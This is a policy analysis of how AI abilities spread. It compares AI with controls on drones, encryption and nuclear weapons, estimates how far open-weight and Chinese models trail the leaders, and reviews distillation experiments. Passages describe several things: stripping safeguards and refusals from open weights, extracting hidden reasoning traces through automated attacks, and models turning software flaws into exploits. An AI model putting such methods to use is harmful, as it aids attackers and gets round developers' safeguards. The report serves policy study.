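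In June 2017 the Center for a New American Security recommended loosening the rules by treating drones more like ordinary military aircraft and selling them to close partners that agreed to principles for their use (CNAS (2017)). In 2020 the American government announced that it would apply the more lenient rules to large drones that flew slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which covers the Reaper. E-International Relations expected such changes to bring even more drones onto the market. America's refusal to sell had attracted a second supplier, whose sales then led America to stop refusing. This process requires commercial competition and a seller outside the agreement, but not much hostility between the two states.

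Chinese developers of open-weight AI models occupy a similar position. American companies keep their best models private or restrict who may use them, and customers abroad can use a somewhat weaker Chinese model instead. The two cases differ after delivery. An armed drone needs missiles, spare parts, a control station and trained crews, so China keeps some influence over its customers and earns money from each new aircraft. Moonshot AI, by contrast, cannot take back the weights of Kimi K3 from anyone who already has them.

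### Encryption and the control of a file

For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily get export permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A key is a secret number, and a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, spent eight days trying these values on borrowed computers until he could read a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. At the same speed, finding a 128-bit key, the length used in the American version, would have taken far longer than the age of the universe.

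Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already made strong encryption available for free. He finished PGP, a program for encrypting email and files, in 1991, when the Senate was considering a measure that urged companies to give the government access to private messages. An acquaintance posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon spread abroad. Zimmermann acted because of a dispute with his own government, without payment or threats from a foreign rival. In 1992, volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped produce the next major version, which replaced his own weak cipher with a stronger one from Switzerland. Within about a year, the export controls were restricting an American product that foreigners had improved.

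Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, because the export rules did not apply to printed matter. When a later version appeared in print, volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program, so nobody had to export it electronically. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules in court, arguing that source code is a form of speech. A panel of federal appeal judges agreed with him in May 1999, but the court later withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case.

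American companies relied on a different argument, foreign availability. If buyers can get an equally good product from another country, an export control protects nobody and the exporting country loses sales. American law already allowed the government to lift controls on ordinary commercial goods for this reason. When President Clinton moved encryption from the munitions list to the commercial rules in 1996, he excluded it from those provisions, saying that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed.

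His position had some merit, because a foreign program that few people install does less to hide messages from intelligence agencies than strong encryption built into the most popular American browser. But the number of foreign products kept growing. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. In December 1998 the United States had persuaded 32 other countries to agree on common limits, but the agreement exempted software in the public domain and let each government apply the limits in its own way.

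The White House announced in September 1999 that it would relax the controls, and new rules followed in January 2000. Companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Competition from abroad was one reason for the change. Others were the court cases, pressure from the software industry and the growth of online shopping, which needed secure connections.

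The controls probably slowed the use of strong encryption abroad, since most people use whatever comes with their software. They did little to keep it from people who wanted it, such as a foreign army or a careful criminal. They also had a lasting side effect, because programmers never removed the weak export-grade methods from some browsers and websites. In 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could trick these modern systems into using them.

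Weights, like PGP, are a file, and one release makes later controls on the file largely useless. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas K3 needs a set of expensive processors, so an export control on chips can still affect who uses K3 after its release. A capable programmer could also write an encryption program from published mathematics, while few developers can train a frontier model. The argument from foreign availability therefore applies much less to a model with no foreign equal.

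### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

| | Number of suppliers | Cost of copying | Scarce inputs | Effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few, and most joined a cartel after 1975 | Years of work, even with a stolen design | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Hostility sped up copying and weakened the cartel, while shared fears strengthened it |
| Armed drones | Few at first, with a major seller outside the agreement | Millions of dollars for each large aircraft | Engines, sensors, missiles and trained crews | A second supplier sold where the first refused |
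| Encryption software | Hundreds of foreign products by 1999 | Almost nothing | An ordinary computer | Foreign competition weakened the case for controls, while hostility between states mattered little |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the nuclear precedent when they propose that rival powers keep the most dangerous AI models from everyone else. Horowitz rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in his 2018 article on AI and the balance of power. He described AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to any weapon. Most countries could do without nuclear weapons with little harm to their economies, but a country that did without AI might fall behind in medicine, industry and administration as well as war.

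The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. This bargain was workable because suppliers could sell a power reactor without the plant that extracts plutonium from its fuel. AI developers can't separate civilian from harmful uses as cleanly, because the same ability to find software flaws helps programmers repair them and intruders exploit them. A developer can train a model to refuse to help intruders, but someone who has the weights can often undo this with further training. Selling access through a monitored service is closer to the treaty's bargain, since customers get the benefits and the supplier can watch for misuse.

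Inspection also poses a problem for the nuclear analogy. An inspector can weigh uranium and check the total against a reactor's records, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so a similar check would not reveal the copy. Supporters can reply that the comparison should be with chips, which resemble enrichment plants much more than weights do. Advanced chips are scarce, few companies can make them, and large clusters use enough electricity to be hard to hide.

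Even controls on chips are less durable than controls on plutonium. A simple bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. A limit on large computing clusters would have to become stricter every year to cover the same ability, and eventually it would cover machines that ordinary businesses own.

The best comparison therefore changes as a model ages. When only one or two developers can train a model of a given strength, the nuclear case is useful, because a few holders can still agree to keep the weights private. Once other developers have trained their own, the situation is more like encryption in 1999. Now that Moonshot has released K3, an American ban on publishing equally strong models would withhold very little from anyone. A ban on publishing a much stronger model would work until a developer outside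 its reach caught up and chose to publish.

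## How far followers trail the leading models

The value of a ban on publishing leading models depends on how far behind other developers are. Analysts measure this lag as the time between the best model first reaching a chosen score on a test and a follower reaching the same score. Estimates for 2026 range from two months to more than eight, largely because analysts use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

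### Measuring one follower

Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines their results on many tests into one number. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, scores 150. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 and seems to be the first open-weight model to pass 150. Open-weight models therefore trailed by 256 days at that score. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released thirteen days before Kimi K2.6, scored 0.06 points below 150, but that difference is meaningless because each score is uncertain by several points.

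K2.6's lag is much shorter if we measure it from the first model to reach K2.6's own score of 151.6. That model was apparently Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days before K2.6. The best score had hardly risen in the fifteen weeks after GPT-5, so a follower that beat GPT-5 by a small margin made up all fifteen weeks at once.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), uses this second method. It measures a follower's lag as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the follower's own release. On Artificial Analysis's index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 in June 2026, which put it 3.4 months behind. By then Anthropic's Fable 5 was nine points above both.

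A follower's lag is also smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until the next release, so Epoch averages it over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the test scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

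### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI's method gives an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. The method is generous to open-weight models, because a model can score below an older one in 95 of 100 recalculations and still count as its equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure also fits Epoch's other data better. Open-weight models trailed by eight points on average, and the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of eight points equals nearly seven months of progress.

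Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of three months and about seven points from January 2023 to October 2025. It also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The Chinese lag is longer partly because some of the best open-weight models early in this period were American, including Meta's Llama.

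The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scores AI models with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

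In April 2026 CAISI (2026) used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800 against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results showed it level with models that were two months old.

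Most of that disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. CAISI also used a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or its training data may happen to contain the answers. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

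The LessWrong analysis also raises an objection to private tests. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and poor hosting can lower a model's score. This objection doesn't apply to CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines it set up itself and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. CAISI does have a stake in the contest. NIST, its parent agency, notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. But CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones where DeepSeek did worst.

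CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old. The lag appears to have shrunk by two months, but this may be partly due to a change in the tests. They no longer included abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had scored 46 per cent to GPT-5.5's 79. On the private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro.

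Kimi K3 made the disagreement much sharper in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. By that measure, it might lag by only weeks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, and Fable 5 on 12. It is harder to tune a model for users' votes than for a fixed exam, but votes mostly reward pleasing answers to everyday requests, and a model that excels at those can be much weaker at long or unusual tasks.

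The best estimate for the first half of 2026 seems to be that followers trailed the leading models by six to eight months in general ability. A small test from September gives little sign that K3 closed the gap. Epoch AI asked models to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture and found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months (*Open-weight models*).

### Estimates of cyber skills

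The most detailed figures on the lag in a single skill, cybersecurity, come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

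AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours to break through. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. These results produced AISI's headline range of four to seven months. V4 Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leader in cyber skills even at its release, so V4 Pro's lag on this test must be longer than the headline range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may stop making progress because it lacks persistence rather than hacking skill.

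AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Separate tests by CAISI support the new figure, since CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. But AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 had brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

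K3 had not matched them by July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but far behind the leaders' 28.5. The joint report does not give the lag in months. By October, Epoch had put the lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months on its cyber index.

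| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 in general ability, 4 in cyber skills |
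| AISI | Open-weight models, cyber skills, 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber skills, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

All these cyber comparisons may overstate the practical advantage of using a closed model to attack others. In the joint test and its own report on GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the American companies' monitoring and filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers cannot do that, but anyone who holds open weights can remove the safeguards. A criminal may therefore find a model that is six months behind but complies with every request more useful than the leading one. According to Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

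### Followers outside China

Scores for developers outside the United States and China are mostly old. Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral released in April 2024, scored 121 on Epoch's index, five points below the first GPT-4, which was already thirteen months old. Falcon-40B, which a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, scored 104. Epoch lists a Mistral model from August 2025 without a score. These few figures suggest that developers in other countries were further behind than Chinese developers are now, but they don't show whether the gap has since narrowed or widened.

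Some American companies also trail the leaders. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April 2026, 62 days after Opus 4.6 had passed that score. By the same method, Moonshot's K2.6 trailed by 153 days. Meta's shorter lag is to be expected, since it has far more chips than Moonshot and can recruit more easily from the leading companies, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

The best-known early case is the replication of GPT-3, which Ben Cottier studied in 2022 for the research group Rethink Priorities. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind trained a stronger model, Gopher, by the end of that year but did not announce it until December 2021. DeepMind therefore trailed OpenAI by seven months, although the announcements were eighteen months apart. Outsiders waited longer for weights. Meta shared the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, with researchers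 in May 2022, and an international group of volunteers released BLOOM two months later.

Cottier concluded that the cost of computing held followers back the most, followed by a shortage of engineers who could manage such large training runs. Publicity about GPT-3 and openly available research and software helped followers. Improved methods seem to have saved them little computing, since Epoch estimates that both OPT-175B and BLOOM took somewhat more to train than GPT-3. Catching up also did not require a hostile state, because Meta, which developed OPT-175B, was an American competitor, and BLOOM's developers worked across borders with French public support.

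### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag measures time, but a user or an opponent faces the difference in ability. The two are related by the speed at which the leaders improve:

gap in ability = lag × leaders' yearly improvement

The best score on Epoch's index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The later pace was about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 before. A follower three months behind at the old pace trailed by 2 points, while one four months behind at the new pace trails by 5. Even if the lag had stayed at three months, the gap would have nearly doubled, to 3.75 points.

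The gaps Epoch measured directly grew much less, from seven points to eight. Its earlier average mixes months before the acceleration with many months after it, and its generous rule makes the lags look small but doesn't affect the gaps in points. The arithmetic therefore shows how a gap could grow unnoticed, but the data do not confirm that it grew that much.

Scores on individual tests can rise much faster than the index. On the IKEA test, the leading score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. If it rose steadily, a follower seven months behind would have scored about 36 percentage points below the leader.

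When the leaders speed up, followers must also speed up to keep the lag constant. Much of the leaders' acceleration came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, the first full model of this kind, scored about 143 in December 2024. Just over five months later, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142. DeepSeek had evidently found or learned a way to train such models, so the new method had spread as well as the older abilities.

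### Whether rivalry changed the lag

More Chinese companies now build models near the frontier than a few years ago. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of companies were reaching the front rank within China. It is unclear whether competition among followers has shortened the lag. Epoch's average estimate rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Each estimate depends on a handful of releases, so neither change is firm evidence of a trend.

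More followers should shorten the lag even if none of them works faster, because analysts measure the best one. Suppose, for illustration, that each follower's lag is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 14 months, the range Epoch found for Chinese models. A single follower would trail by 9 months on average, and the best of five by about 5.7. With more followers, new models also come out more often. If one comes out every six months, the average lag is three months longer than the lag on release day. If three companies took turns, so that a model of similar relative strength came out every two months, that difference would fall to one month.

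More leaders have the opposite effect and lengthen the lag, because the frontier is the best of their models. A new American company that overtook OpenAI and Anthropic would lengthen every Chinese lag without slowing any Chinese developer. Whether more competitors lengthen or shorten the lag therefore depends on how many are near the front and how many are chasing.

Even a clear change in the lag would have several possible causes besides rivalry between states:

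- Distillation can shorten the lag.
- Tuning to public tests makes the lag look shorter, and a crowded field of followers gives each company more reason to do it.
- Limits on computing power lengthen the lag. Export controls are a result of hostility between states, but a follower could also be short of chips because it has little money.
- Leaders sometimes keep their best models private for commercial or safety reasons. The lag then looks shorter although nothing has spread.

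DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a rough test of whether a follower needed help beyond better methods. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which CAISI considered equal to V4 Pro. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability three- to tenfold a year, DeepSeek should have trailed by 10 to 21 months, but it trailed by about eight and a half. Such a short lag would require a fifteenfold yearly cut, so DeepSeek may have used another route, such as distillation. But Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If OpenAI used half as much computing power, a sixfold yearly cut would be enough, and better methods alone could explain the lag.

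The choice of index can create or remove a trend. In a graph based on Artificial Analysis's index, the lag seemed to collapse in the most recent months. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the graph using Epoch's index, and the result looked markedly different.

The lag in each skill might reveal more about followers' motives than the average lag does. If Waltz's theory of imitation is right, followers should catch up first in skills with military uses. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern, with a lag of four months in cyber skills and six overall, but K3 was near the top in web design and far behind in hacking. GLM-5.2's cyber skills could also easily be a by-product of a commercial plan, since the companies behind both models sell programming tools, and a model that is good at finding faults in software can often exploit them too.

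Rivalry's effect on the lag is hard to isolate because nobody can observe the same years with fewer developers or friendlier governments. GPT-3 came out in a calmer period, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the public waited about two years for comparable weights. Rivalry might explain why the wait is now months, but so might cheaper computing, better public tools and a much larger market for AI. Comparing K2.6's lag with Meta's shorter one in 2026 removes some of those differences because both come from the same period, but Meta also had more chips, more money and a closer pool of experienced staff.

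## Experiments on training one model from another's answers

DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed GPT-5 by less time than the estimated computing power behind the two models would suggest, and one possible reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The technique dates back at least to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the US Senate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes the resulting loss of performance as minimal. Experiments support this for some skills, but the outcome depends heavily on the student model, the prompts and how much of the teacher model's reasoning is included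 in the training data.

### From answers to training data

A developer collects prompts, such as programming problems, and sends them to the teacher model. The developer saves the answers, usually throws out the bad ones, and trains the student model to reproduce the rest. Each answer is paid for once and can be used to train any number of students. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a second OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

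The student learns one token at a time. It reads the prompt and the teacher's answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*. A token to which the student gave a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 50 per cent adds only 0.7. The calculation needs only the teacher's text, so guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, as CNAS (2026) points out.

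A reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, shows a student model the method, the false starts and the checks. The answer alone, which may be a single number in a hard mathematics problem, teaches the student almost nothing about how to solve the next one. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how one model learned to write such traces through reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems, and a program rewarded it for correct answers and for following a required layout. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Anyone who obtains traces like these can train a student on them without repeating the reinforcement learning.

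### What early imitators gained

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley reported the best-known negative result in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal or better.

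Automatic tests contradicted the crowd workers' judgments. Training on the conversations did not improve the students' scores for general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes lowered them. In one example, a student answered a technical question in ChatGPT's confident style, with an overview, a list and a summary, but nearly everything it said was wrong. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from its original training than a student could learn from about a thousandth as much data.

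Narrow imitation worked much better. When the Berkeley team used ChatGPT to write about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one test, a student model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. A follower can therefore copy one skill with a small, well-chosen set of prompts, but needs an enormous and varied set to match the teacher's general ability.

### Learning from full reasoning traces

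DeepSeek later ran a comparison more favourable to distillation, with a larger student and much better data. It took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, and trained one copy on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1 and another by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled copy scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024 and the other 47.0, and that the gap was smaller on graduate-level science questions, at 62.1 against 55.0.

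The way reinforcement learning assigns credit helps explain the result. For each problem, DeepSeek's method samples 16 answers and gives answer *i* an "advantage" of (*r*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), where *r*ᵢ is its reward. Counting only the reward for correctness, if four of the 16 are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, as often happens with a weak model, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem. A teacher's trace gives a weak model a successful attempt to copy, with a target for every token instead of one reward for the whole answer.

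*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) goes beyond training a student model on a teacher model's answers. The student writes its own attempts, and the teacher grades each token. Lu argues that this denser feedback greatly reduces the computing needed. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for those tokens, which Gudibande and colleagues list among the things that sellers of closed models hide. A rival who can only buy answers is therefore limited to the simpler method of training on them.

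DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. That is appropriate for a follower, because someone else has already paid it. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and had every token of its reasoning, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the reasoning traces. The student was more than twice the size of the largest student in the Berkeley study, and DeepSeek chose problems whose answers it could largely check.

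### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

A student model can improve through distillation without gaining knowledge unique to the teacher. *Style over Substance* (2025) compared students trained on traces from a leading reasoning model with students trained on traces from an ordinary model, into which the researchers had built the structure and typical wording of reasoning. The second group did about as well as the first. Much of the benefit in that experiment seems to have come from learning to lay out a problem and check the work, which the student could then do with knowledge it already had.

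Small models can also be effective teachers. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model both the problem and its solution, and rewarded it for explanations that helped a student model. Its raw explanations taught students better than carefully edited reasoning traces from models many times its size. This approach needs problems with known solutions, so it is less useful for tasks that only the leading models can do.

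A poor match between teacher and student can make the student worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, an analysis on LessWrong, trained students on other models' replies to everyday chat prompts and tested them on unrelated tasks, including olympiad problems. Scores often fell, apparently because the students had taken on an unfamiliar style of reasoning. A little further training in their original style recovered most of the loss, so a competent developer could probably repair the damage with little compute.

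These results make it hard to tell from a student model's improvement how much its teacher contributed. A fair test needs a control group of students trained on equally well-made data from a weaker teacher or from the students themselves.

### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

OpenAI published the most relevant experiment on a closed frontier developer's models in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. Every training run began from the same pretrained student. Some students learned from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, which customers normally see, and others learned from its exact reasoning traces. The teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive security, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI wanted to know whether harmless-looking work could teach a student skills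 that are also useful for attacks.

After the first round of training, the students with exact traces usually did better on cyber tests. OpenAI then gave both kinds of student further reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO, the students with exact traces were then ahead only at the highest computing power tested and fell behind with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes a slightly broader advantage that persisted at "higher inference budgets", meaning when the students could do more computation for each answer. Neither account gives scores, so the size of the transfer is unknown, though its direction is fairly clear.

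OpenAI's results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. After further training, which a serious follower would do anyway, the exact traces helped only students with plenty of computing power, possibly because students trained on exact traces reason at greater length and do badly when they have to stop early. The design also measures what exact traces add to ordinary outputs, not how much a student gains from ordinary outputs alone. If that gain is large, hiding the traces leaves most of the problem in place. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

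### OpenAI's test of its protections

OpenAI also tested how often automated attackers could recover reasoning that its models are meant to keep hidden. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports pooled results from six attacking models, which adapted to the target model's replies. For reasoning from an earlier request, the average success rate was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. For reasoning from the current request, the rates were 22.9 and 0.9 per cent, respectively.

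If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who wanted 10,000 traces from earlier requests would have needed about 18,500 attempts before the change and 5 million after it. That many attempts would be expensive and much easier to notice. But this is the developer's own test, and skilled people working for months may find weaknesses that six automated attackers missed. The drop in the success rate also applies only to extracting hidden reasoning. Paying customers still receive the answers, summaries and tool use that OpenAI's other group of student models learned from.

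### Whether safeguards carry over

OpenAI warns that a student model can acquire its teacher's dangerous abilities without the safeguards that limited their use. Training on the teacher's answers cannot copy filters or account monitoring, because these run on the seller's machines. It is less clear whether refusals carry over, because a developer trains them into the model and they appear in its outputs.

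In an older test, Gudibande and colleagues found that student models trained on ChatGPT's conversations produced less toxic text than their base models, so some of the teacher's restraint transferred. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found no such transfer of political censorship. Their company, CTGT, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to an American open-weight model. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher for subjects sensitive in China than for matched controls. The students improved at finance but were no more censored than the original American model.

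The training data probably account for the difference. Everyday conversations give a model many occasions to be polite or decline, while financial problems give it few reasons to censor anything. A copier who wants hacking skills would presumably discard refusals, so the student would learn the skill and little of the caution. That remains an inference, because toxic language and censorship are imperfect proxies for help with a cyberattack. Yu and colleagues were also promoting CTGT's own finance model. However, they reported that a student trained on its own outputs scored as well as one taught by the stronger Chinese model, which makes the teacher seem less important.

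### From experiments to rivals' models

Developers can cheaply transfer skills from one model to another through a service that anyone can buy. Assuming that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would cost about $60,000 at the $15 per million tokens that providers charge for Kimi K3's output. That is just over 1 per cent of a $5 million training budget. Copying a model's abilities more broadly costs far more. Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training at ByteDance, said in December 2026 that adding several trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly makes a model much stronger (IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026)). At K3's price, each trillion would cost $15 million.

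Zhu also explained why ByteDance had decided against distillation. Gains from training on another model's answers hide how good a team's own pretraining was, so the team does not learn how to build the next model. Zhu expects distilled data to become less useful as models do more of their reasoning in forms that people cannot read. ByteDance admits that it trails the leading American companies, so it has a reason to present its slower route as a principle, but the argument is plausible. If the argument is right, distillation helps a follower narrow the gap now but may make it harder for that follower to take the lead.

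None of these experiments can show how much of a particular Chinese model came from American answers. To find out, its developer would have to retrain it without those answers and compare the two versions. According to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, Washington believes that the use of American models has contributed significantly to narrowing the gap, while people in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs. The experiments are compatible with both accounts.

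The technique also does not depend on hostility between states. The Berkeley researchers copied an American model, DeepSeek copied its own, and CTGT used a Chinese model to train an American one. The number of developers may matter more, especially if some of them publish their weights. R1 outputs its full reasoning, and anyone who runs a copy can collect as many traces as their hardware can produce. No company can cut off that access, so hiding the traces of closed models protects only the abilities that open-weight models do not yet have.

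## Reported distillation campaigns, theft and movement of researchers

Experiments cannot show how much a particular Chinese model gained from training on American models' answers, so the dispute over actual copying depends on published documents, company records and unnamed informants. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three American government agencies accused most of the leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Their evidence makes it very likely that these developers collected answers in bulk, but it is much weaker on how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

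### What Chinese researchers have published

The evidence outsiders can most easily check comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for an article that The Straits Times ran in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model to organise the work of teams of AI agents, using plans written by GPT-4o.

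These researchers openly described their methods, although OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper came out, so we can learn little from papers like this about how quickly the newest abilities spread. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

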